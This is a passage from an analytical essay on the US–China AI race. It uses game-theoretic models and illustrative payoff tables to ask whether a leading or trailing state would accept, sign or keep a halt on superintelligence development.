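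If the rival is already racing, accelerating is worth 50 in the table and halting 34, or 80 and 76. The severity of a catastrophe doesn't change either difference, because both countries suffer it whichever choice the careful one makes. Tan (2025) builds a theory on this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, the first country to deploy AGI takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms everyone regardless of who causes it. A country that assumes its rival will race therefore races too, however terrible the catastrophe might be. Tan uses the name "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as catastrophe becomes more severe.

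Tan contrasts this with Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice countries face before a race begins. The two results are compatible, because fear of catastrophe can make a joint stop worthwhile even if it doesn't make one country stop alone. The cancellation also assumes that stopping doesn't make the rival's AI safer. If the rival would take more care without a competitor, stopping would reduce the danger, and the size of the catastrophe would affect the decision again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating.

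The main limitation of the RAND model for studying a leading state is that it treats the two countries as equals. They have the same chance of winning when they make the same choice, so each is always worse off, by exactly c, if both accelerate than if both take care. Neither would therefore turn down an agreement that was certain to hold. The model also assumes that one of the countries will build AGI whatever happens, so restraint in the model is closer to a slowdown than to a halt.

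### What a lead changes

A simple calculation shows what happens when one country is more likely to win. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study or government.

Suppose that winning is worth w to the winner and −w to the loser, which makes the winner's advantage 2w. If either country races, there is a chance q of a catastrophe that costs both of them 5. If both race, the United States wins with probability p, which is 0.8. A mutual halt is worth 0 to each. Racing against China is then worth this much to the United States:

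(1 − q) × w × (2p − 1) − 5q

The term 2p − 1 is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Suppose two people agree on these odds and on a 10% chance of catastrophe, but disagree about w, how much winning is worth. For someone who thinks a close second does nearly as well, w might be 0.2. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.5, or about −0.39, so a halt is clearly better. For a believer in decisive strategic advantage, w might be 1. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 − 0.5, or +0.04, so the believer turns down even a halt that is certain to hold.

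The believer prefers racing by only a tiny margin, however. If the chance of catastrophe is 11% instead of 10%, a difference too small for anyone to measure, racing is worth −0.02 and the believer prefers the halt.

To see whether a halt would survive temptation as well, suppose that a country racing alone always wins. Breaking a halt is then worth (1 − q) × w − 5q. With w at 1, the answer depends on the chance of catastrophe:

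- **Below about 10.7%**, the United States prefers a race to a halt, even one it could verify perfectly. This is a deadlock.
- **From 10.7% to 16.7%**, both countries prefer a mutual halt to a race, but each would gain by breaking it. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Above 16.7%**, neither gains by breaking a halt that the other keeps. This is a trust dilemma.

The lower boundary exists only because the United States is the favourite. China, which would probably lose, prefers a mutual halt to a race at every level of risk in this example. Different values of w and p move the boundaries:

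| Value of winning (w) | Leader's chance of winning (p) | Leader refuses a verified halt below | Either side would cheat below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | never refuses | 16.7% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 19.4% | 28.6% |

A larger prize raises both boundaries, but greater confidence in winning raises only the lower one. As the leader's victory becomes more certain, the prisoner's dilemma range, where inspection and penalties could secure a halt, shrinks almost to nothing. Chip controls that make an American victory more likely therefore make the United States less willing to stop. Aschenbrenner recommends offering China a deal once the United States is sure to win, but that is when it has the least reason to accept a halt, so any deal would be on American terms.

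Urgency would enter the calculation through p, the American chance of winning, which could fall during a pause. Suppose that both countries pause until safety research has cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and then race. If the United States still has an 80% chance of winning, the later race is worth 0.32 to it, compared with 0.04 for racing now. If China has caught up, the later race is worth −0.25. Pausing is better for the United States than racing now as long as its chance of winning stays above about 65%.

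A government that dreads losing the race should be more willing to accept a halt that is sure to hold, because even the favourite might lose. Suppose the winner still gains 1 but the loser gets −3 instead of −1. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, the value of racing for the United States falls from 0.32 to −0.06.

The fear of losing matters when the halt might not hold. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, which is high enough to create a trust dilemma, and losing is again worth −1. If China keeps to the halt, the United States loses 0.2 by breaking it. If China cheats, the United States does 1.28 better by racing than by halting. The United States should therefore honour the halt only if it is at least 86% sure that China will. If losing is three times as bad, it has to be 93% sure.

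### Other models of the same choice

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same upper boundary in a slightly different way. It gives both sides an equal chance of winning and calculates how likely catastrophe must be before neither wants to break a halt. This threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + d), where d is how many times worse catastrophe is than winning is good. If catastrophe is five times as bad, the threshold is 16.7%. At nine times it is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%. Ash had claimed that a halt makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%, but the formula gives a threshold that high only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

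The post concludes that an agreement is feasible given AI developers' own risk estimates, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. But its main model leaves out the leader's advantage. The post acknowledges in a note that if one side is more likely to win, the race can be a deadlock for that side when the risk is low, meaning that it prefers racing to a mutual halt. The note describes this as nothing very interesting, but that case matters most for a proposal that needs American consent. The post is right, though, that the severity of catastrophe matters a great deal. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader with an 80% chance of winning refuses a verified halt only when the risk is below about 6%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the leader refuses only when the risk is below 0.6%.

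Deadlock may also arise without a lead. If each side would gain more by winning than it would lose by losing, both may prefer a race when the risk is low. Each then faces something like a fair coin toss that pays 100 for heads and costs 50 for tails.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, or repeated play. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can help sustain restraint. In Root's model, the two countries might have reason to cooperate only when he adds risks that build up over time, such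 as misuse or loss of control. The wonder weapons act like a higher w, and the accumulating risks like a higher q. But because Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma, both countries already want cooperation, and the obstacle is the temptation to sabotage rather than a leader that prefers to race.

Similar patterns appear in models of companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms choosing how fast to develop AI while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race when the danger is low, slow down when it is high, and can settle into either pattern when it is in between. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk relative to their profits each want to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they cannot observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. Two governments that both wanted a halt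 could get stuck in the same way.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that both countries have the same estimate of q, as does the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, who list this assumption among its limitations. Real governments form their own estimates and may hide them. If Washington thinks the risk is 5% and Beijing thinks it is 20%, Washington would refuse a halt that Beijing wanted. Beijing could not safely infer Washington's view from its speeches, because a government has reason to exaggerate the danger if it wants its rival to slow down and to understate it if it wants to keep racing.

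Treating q as fixed is a simplification, because it depends partly on how fast people develop AI and how much safety work they do. A race can therefore create the danger that makes a halt attractive. Valuing a halt at 0 is also a simplification. If superintelligence would bring cures and wealth even to the losing side, a halt would deprive everyone of them. If those benefits are worth 0.2 to each country, with w at 1 and p at 0.8, the United States would refuse a verified halt at any risk below 13.8%, rather than 10.7%.

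Domestic politics can push in either direction. A president who signed a halt might take the blame at once if China seemed to gain, while nobody would see the catastrophe the halt had prevented. But voters may welcome restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. A reader's comment on the post adds that superintelligence might let people live far longer, so an ageing leader could personally lose a great deal from a long halt.

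Companies do most AI development, and they have interests of their own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each gains by reaching the prize earlier but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that suited all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan takes the assumed 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowers it to 25%, the companies still move faster than they would under a common rule.

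American companies might therefore race at a level of risk their government would not accept. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before, because each would still gain as much by speeding up.

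## What reasons does a leader that holds the belief still have to halt?

An AI that could overpower every rival would be enormously valuable to its owner, but it would also frighten those rivals, and losing control of it would be very dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) therefore argues that the assumptions that motivate a race are also the reasons to avoid it.

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. American advocates of racing make the same assumptions when they say that the United States must not come second. Katzke and Futerman conclude from these assumptions that racing risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy.

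### Dangers that come with the belief

If an American superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to stop the project before it was finished, even at some risk of war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid such intervention. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would not need to race it. The United States might try to hide the project, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

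China could also try to keep up by stealing American research, which would make an attack less necessary. If better security at American laboratories prevented the theft, China would have more reason to destroy the technology.

If the belief is true, loss of control is also a more serious risk. An AI able to defeat the armed forces of the great powers could defeat those of the country that built it. It would probably also have improved very quickly, since otherwise rivals would have built something similar. Researchers would then have little time to check that the methods that controlled one version still worked on the next. This argument is weaker if the leader gains dominance slowly, by outgrowing its rival over a decade or more, but the rival would then have longer to see defeat coming and interfere.

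The third danger is that the AI would make a domestic coup much easier. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project director or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Racing increases this danger because developers would work quickly and in secret, with little public oversight. Winning the race might therefore end liberal democracy in the United States, which the race was supposed to protect.

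Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability r, holding back is worth 10r and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. Holding back is therefore better whenever the state thinks there is more than a one in nine chance, or about 11%, that its rival will hold back too.

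If those payoffs were right, even weak inspections could support a halt. But the 11% threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be 50% sure that the other would hold back.

### A leader that thinks the risks are small

The trust dilemma follows easily if states want only to survive. They then value winning only for the safety it brings, so any danger that racing adds is a reason to prefer mutual restraint.

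Even a government that wants only to survive might race if it expected its rival to continue. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. It would prefer a mutual halt if that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. Assurance that China will stop could therefore persuade this government to halt, even if its opinion of its own chances stayed the same.

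A leader that also wants dominance is harder to persuade. In the simple calculation, a leader that holds the belief and has an 80% chance of winning refuses a verified halt when the risk of catastrophe is below 10.7%. If it instead thinks a close second does nearly as well, it refuses only when the risk is below 2.3%. The belief makes the prize five times as large, so catastrophe has to be between four and five times as likely before a halt is equally attractive.

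Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that the strategic advantage from AI and the risk of losing control of it grow together, but they don't show that the two grow at the same rate. They also take no position on how likely loss of control is. A president who puts the risk at 3%, even in a rapid intelligence explosion, could accept their whole argument about loss of control and still prefer to race.

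Several small risks can together give the leader enough reason to halt, however. Suppose the leader assigns a 5% chance each to war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy, treats them as independent, and considers each as bad as the catastrophe in the simple calculation. The chance of at least one of the first two is 9.75%, just below the 10.7% at which the leader would accept a halt. Including the third raises the chance of at least one disaster to 14.3%, which is above that threshold.

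In that example, the decision depends on whether the government counts the end of liberal democracy as a loss. Voters and legislators presumably would, but a president or security agency that expected to control the AI might not, and either would have a great deal of influence over the decision.

### The threat of sabotage

China could attack an American project even if American officials thought it was safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the possibility of such an attack as a deterrent.

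Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, starting with covert interference and moving to physical attacks if necessary. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM the rival acts before the project succeeds.

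Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare sabotaging a rival's AI development to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their clearest trigger for sabotage is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation entirely on its own. States would warn one another about what they would not tolerate, begin with milder measures and add inspections over time. This gives a leader a practical reason to halt, since there is little point in racing for an advantage that its rival will stop it from gaining.

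Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat would work. One of their earlier objections, which Mazarr summarises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide underground, and depends on fragile supply chains and poorly secured laboratories.

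However, the American lead is only about six months, so China could erase it with sabotage that delayed the leading projects by that long, without destroying the whole American AI industry. The RAND objection is stronger against the claim that sabotage could permanently stop a determined country from building superintelligence.

The RAND researchers also doubt that either side would know when to act. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable, and AI development has no obvious point at which an attack becomes necessary. They fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can deter without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect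 an intelligence explosion to take months or years, which would leave time to react.

The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing, because an attack that shuts down a power grid is visible to everyone, while a company that hands its research over to AI may look much the same from outside. A vague limit is more dangerous when a state can cross it without its rival noticing, or appear to cross it when it has not.

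Another objection is that the threat of a rival destroying its AI programme might not deter a racing state. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an argument by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses its programme whether it halts or a rival destroys it, so it might as well race and hope to finish first.

The simple calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose the United States puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, so that racing is worth 0.32 to it and a halt is worth 0. Now add a chance that China attacks before the race is over. These illustrative figures show how likely an attack must be before a halt becomes the better choice:

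| Result of the attack | Value to the United States | A halt is better if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries end up where a halt would have left them | 0 | no chance is high enough |
| A limited conflict stops the race | −0.5 | 39% |
| China goes on to win the race | −1 | 24% |
| A war as bad as the catastrophe | −5 | 6% |

Rehman and colleagues are right about the first row, because the threat of an attack cannot make a halt more attractive if the attack would only take away what a halt would have taken anyway. The threat matters when an attack would leave the United States worse off than a halt would, particularly if it could lead to a major war. If American officials put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, racing is worth only 0.04, and a war risk of just under 1% is enough to make them prefer a halt.

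### How likely is an attack?

Karl Mueller, in the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, is sceptical that competition over AI would lead to a major war. Governments often have reasons to fear or hate one another but rarely go to war, because deterrence usually works. China could not bomb American data centres anonymously, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage would be harder to trace and so harder to deter, but attacks small enough to hide would probably do less damage.

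China might also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, obtain the results through espionage and then put them to better use. Attacking American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to copy. But a government that believed in a decisive strategic advantage would consider it dangerous to rely on copying, since it might not be able to copy anything once the United States had won.

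Mueller allows that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss might act out of desperation, as Japan's leaders did when they started a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought their position would otherwise become hopeless. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments because its players did not have to live with the consequences, but it suggests that people who take the belief seriously find an attack easy to justify.

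The more convinced American officials are that victory would be permanent, the more seriously they should take the possibility that Chinese officials will agree and act on that belief. They can dismiss the danger only if they think China doubts that victory would be permanent, cannot do much damage or still expects to catch up. Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring, although he notes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it because they need investors.

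The fear of attack supports only some kinds of halt. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period in which governments cannot tell how close their rivals are to a breakthrough. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage disagrees because speed encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument counts against a slowdown that each side conducts in secret, but much less against a halt with inspections, which would let each government see what the other was doing.

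The threat of sabotage could also help enforce a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. If each side expected the other to find and disable a secret project, neither would gain much by starting one. The threat partly answers Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating, but it works only if inspectors or spies discover the project before it succeeds.

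### Surviving the race instead of stopping it

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States harder to hurt. The country would strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. The proposal draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It aims to avoid disaster and keep America's options open however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

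Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The two countries would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while the United States dispersed and protected its own, prepared society for accidents and misuse, and kept up with its rivals. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country total power. This forecast is a reason to reject the belief, so it will not reassure a leader who expects a sudden intelligence explosion. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not depend on such a forecast.

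If a Rideout strategy allowed American companies to survive sabotage and carry on, the threat of sabotage would be a weaker reason to halt. But if the United States could also withstand a rival's breakthrough, coming second would be less frightening. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, making second place more valuable can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, so resilience could also make a halt easier to keep.

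Resilience may also conflict with MAIM, which depends on each side remaining able to disable the other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting AI development too heavily could look like a drastic escalation, because it might suggest that the state was preparing to win whatever its rivals did. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot both make itself as safe as possible from attack and reassure its rival by remaining vulnerable. Some measures avoid most of this problem. For example, keeping spare capacity in several places makes sabotage less useful without giving the United States a new way to attack China.

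### Spending the lead on safety

A lead gives a country time to be careful. If careful development takes four months longer and the rival is six months behind, the leader can take the extra time and still finish first. Aschenbrenner uses this argument to support racing, and Dario Amodei uses a version of it too. It can also support a pause, because the leader can pause at less risk than its rival can.

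Roussel and colleagues put this into a mathematical model of two countries that each choose to race or to pause. It uses four main quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap between the countries, which combines such things as computing power, research progress and the size of their economies. At 0 they are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and leaves the loser with 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W is 1.
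- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each country, measured against the value of a safe victory. At 5, it is five times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- σ measures uncertainty. When it is low, even a small lead usually decides the race. When it is high, the outcome depends more on luck.

In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the countries always wins, so σ is uncertainty about which country wins, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

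Each country also has a safety level, s. A country that pauses has a level of 1, which means its AI is certain to be safe if it wins. A country that races has a level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. A country that races while the other pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability.

Suppose W is 1, the most extreme form of the belief, and σ is 0.1. If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 88% with a lead (Δ) of 0.2. If the leader pauses while its rival races, its effective lead shrinks to 0.05 and its chance of winning falls to 62%. If it races while its rival pauses, its effective lead grows to 0.35 and its chance rises to 97%.

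A country should pause when C is high enough to outweigh the better chance of winning that racing would give it. With these numbers, the formulas for the threshold become:

- If the rival pauses: C = 5.18 × chance of losing − 1
- If the rival races: C = 19.73 × chance of losing − 1

When both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of losing if they are level. If the lead is 0.2, the leader has a 12% chance of losing and the trailing state has an 88% chance.

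| Country | Pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is above | Pauses against a racing rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either country, when level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, with a lead of 0.2 | pauses at any cost | 1.4 |
| Trailing state, 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The leader pauses alongside its rival at any value of C because racing would reduce the prize it can expect, even if a catastrophe did no other harm. Racing would raise its chance of winning from 88% to 97%, but 15% of those victories would end in catastrophe, so its chance of a safe victory would fall to about 83%.

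The trailing state has much more to gain from racing while the leader pauses, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Most of those victories would be safe, so it holds back only if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

Combining the two countries' choices gives four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Countries level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
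|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing state races | does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

When C is below 1.4 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader would pause if its rival did. But the trailing state races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. In the Subversion range, the leader pauses even though its rival races, because its lead gives it a good chance of winning and it doesn't want to add to the danger.

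Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two evenly matched countries will pause together when C is above 0.8, instead of 1.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect, because racing then improves a country's chance of winning by less.

### Why the leader no longer refuses

In the simple calculation, a confident leader could refuse even a perfectly verified halt. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, that leader never prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause, because a pause in their model doesn't end the contest. Both countries stop taking risks, and one of them eventually wins safely. A leader with an 88% chance of winning a race still has an 88% chance after a mutual pause, without the 15% chance of catastrophe.

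This result supports a slowdown, or a temporary halt that preserves the lead, much better than a permanent end to development. If a permanent halt is worth 0.5 to each country, halfway between winning and losing, the leader may prefer to race. When the lead is 0.2, a mutual race is worth about 0.75 − 0.15C to the leader, so it refuses the permanent halt if C is below about 1.7, and deadlock becomes possible again.

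A pause that lets China catch up has the same effect. It lowers the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 50%, so the pause is also worth 0.5 to the leader. Roussel and colleagues assume the gap stays fixed, but theft, new chips or better algorithms could close it.

These numbers also cannot show whether today's lead is large enough, because Δ has no fixed relationship to months and the paper does not estimate its value for the United States and China. If a six-month lead corresponds to a Δ of 0.2, it is large enough for the leader to be careful. If it corresponds to 0.02, the two countries are almost level, and the leader will pause alongside its rival only if C is above about 1.3. The size of the lead matters less than how it compares with the time that safety work takes, and nobody knows how long that work would take for superintelligence.

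### Close races and what rivals know

Roussel and colleagues build on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which reaches a gloomier conclusion about small leads. In the 2016 model, each team can choose any level of safety from 0 to 1. More safety slows a team down, and the team that is ahead after this slowdown is certain to win. In this model, a catastrophe is never worse than losing everything to a rival.

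Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, everyone knows it, and the winner takes everything. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by choosing any level below 0.3. The rival will do so, because a nearly 30% chance of a safe victory is better for it than certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.2. The rival could then win only with almost no safety, which is hardly worth trying. The leader stays in first place, but its victory has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe.

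In both models, a larger lead lets the leader take more care over safety. But Armstrong and colleagues let countries reduce safety by small amounts, while Roussel and colleagues offer only a full race or a full pause. That all-or-nothing choice makes pausing look more stable than it may be. When two countries are level in Roussel and colleagues' model, each will pause alongside the other if C is above 1.6. If one of them could accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 52.5%, which would be worthwhile unless C was above about 3.8. Roussel and colleagues defend the simpler choice as closer to how governments make policy, although they suggest adding an intermediate option in future work.

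In the 2016 model, knowing more about a rival's abilities can also make a race more dangerous. A team that cannot tell who is ahead has less reason to give up safety for a tiny advantage, because it does not know whether that advantage would change the result. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause more stable in their model.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager conclude in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) that rivals may take fewer risks after discovering they are far apart, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, but may take more if they discover they are nearly level.

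Inspectors checking a halt would reassure each government that the other had stopped, but they might also reveal how small the gap between them was. If the United States learned that its lead was three months instead of eight, it would have less time to spend on safety and more reason to worry about what would happen when the halt ended. Inspectors could reduce this problem by checking only whether a country was training new models, not how capable its existing ones were.

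## Does fear of permanent dominance make the trailing state more or less eager for a halt?

A halt also needs China's consent. China could prefer a halt to losing the race but reject the terms on offer, or it could sign an agreement and then cheat. Fear of American dominance affects these decisions differently, so this section considers separately whether China would want a halt, whether it would sign one, and whether it would comply.

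### Wanting the race to stop

The simple calculation used for the leader also works for the trailing state. Racing is worth this much to China:

(1 − q) × w × (1 − 2p) − 5q

As before, q is the chance of catastrophe, w is what the winner gains and the loser loses, and p is the chance that the United States wins. A halt that causes China no loss is worth 0 to it. To separate the fear of American dominance from the fear of AI itself, suppose q is only 1%.

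If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth −0.17 to a Chinese government that thinks a close second does nearly as well as the winner (w = 0.2), and −0.64 to one that thinks the winner will dominate (w = 1). Both would prefer a halt with no drawbacks, but the government that fears domination would gain nearly four times as much from one. It has reason to welcome almost anything that stops the United States, whether a treaty or sabotage.

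Fear of dominance makes a state more eager for a halt only if the state expects to lose. If China expects to win, the effect reverses. Suppose its leaders put the American chance of winning at 45%. Racing is then worth −0.03 if the prize, w, is 0.2 and +0.05 if w is 1, so the larger prize turns a slight preference for a halt into a preference for racing.

Even a state that expects to lose would gain little from some kinds of halt. A slowdown that removed all risk of catastrophe but left the United States with an 80% chance of winning afterwards would be worth −0.6 to the frightened Chinese government, hardly better than the −0.64 it expects from racing now. China would still lose if the United States won safely, so it would want a halt that lasts or gives it time to catch up.

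Fear also gives a trailing state a reason to act early. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower's toughest response to a self-improving leader prevents a 100-fold income gap in about 25% of runs if it comes early. It works about half as often if the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own. A milder policy, which limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI, succeeds in fewer than 1% of runs when the follower waits that long.

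Sytsma's follower acts alone and cannot negotiate a treaty. A halt should work better than either policy because it would stop the leader's self-improvement directly. But the leader must agree to it, and has less reason to agree as it grows more confident of winning. A trailing state that takes the danger seriously should therefore ask for a halt while the race is still close, but that is also when it is most likely to think it can win.

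### Do followers give up?

China might also accept second place. Economists have studied when competitors do this in patent races, where several firms pay for research and the first to invent something takes most of the profit.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that a tiny head start can be enough to make a rival quit. In their first model, the longer a firm has been doing research, the more likely it is to make the discovery. The race is profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay until the end. The firm that started first will always have more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. Both firms can foresee that the follower will have to quit then, so the follower quits at the start to save its money.

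In another of their models, firms move towards the invention in steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost, and it learns what its rival did only afterwards. A follower two or more steps behind quits, because even if it sprints while the leader takes one step, it will still be behind when the leader finds out. A follower one step behind sometimes sprints in the hope of catching up before the leader finds out.

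In the equations of Fudenberg and colleagues, a larger prize makes the follower more likely to give up when the leader is one step from the end and the follower is two, although they say it makes the follower try harder. If one step costs 4 and a sprint costs 10, doubling the prize from 100 to 200 raises the leader's chance of sprinting from 80% to 90% and the follower's chance of giving up from 88% to 94%. A larger prize does lengthen the part of the race in which a follower one step behind keeps trying. It makes no difference to a follower two steps behind, which has no chance of winning.

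In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) find that when luck affects progress in a race, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. If AI followed this pattern, China would ease off when far behind and race hardest when it had nearly caught up.

Laboratory experiments give these theories mixed support. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had pairs of players choose how much to invest in a series of races. Players invested most when they were level and least when they were behind, much as the theory predicts. But Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2002), an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and that races did not become one-sided as the gap widened.

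States also have reasons to keep racing that most firms lack. Fudenberg and colleagues' first result holds only if the race loses money when both firms stay in. If the winner of the AI race would dominate the loser, research costs are small next to the stakes, and even a modest chance of winning makes it worth continuing. Quitting a patent race ends a firm's losses, but a state that quits still has to live with the winner. In the simple calculation with w at 1, quitting is worth −1.04 to China because the United States then wins for certain, while racing with a 20% chance of winning is worth −0.64.

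China would have reason to keep improving its AI even with no hope of finishing first, because Chinese AI can earn money and run factories even if American AI is better. In a patent race, by contrast, the loser usually gains little from its research.

China may also need to keep doing research to copy American models. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players could learn from a rival's research only in rounds when they also invested, and those who had just benefited invested more in the next round. A Chinese company likewise needs skilled researchers and chips to use a stolen American model. Parker Whitfill raises the possibility in a forum post that China could overtake the United States by using a copied model to train a better one. As long as that might happen, a government that fears being dominated will probably keep racing unless it can get an acceptable halt.

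### What a freeze would cost the state in second place

A freeze would keep China in second place. Suppose Chinese leaders value that outcome at −0.3 and q is still 1%. The −0.3 is invented, like the other figures in the calculation.

| What China believes | w | American chance of winning | Value of racing | Value of a freeze | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A close second does nearly as well | 0.2 | 80% | −0.17 | −0.30 | refuses |
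| The winner dominates, and China will probably lose | 1 | 80% | −0.64 | −0.30 | accepts |
| The winner dominates, and China is slightly ahead of even odds | 1 | 45% | +0.05 | −0.30 | refuses |

The government in the first row would like the race to stop but won't accept this freeze, even if it is certain to lose, because losing would leave it only about 0.25 worse off. The government in the second row accepts because it prefers permanent inferiority to probable domination. The third government fears domination just as much as the second, but it thinks it can avoid it by winning.

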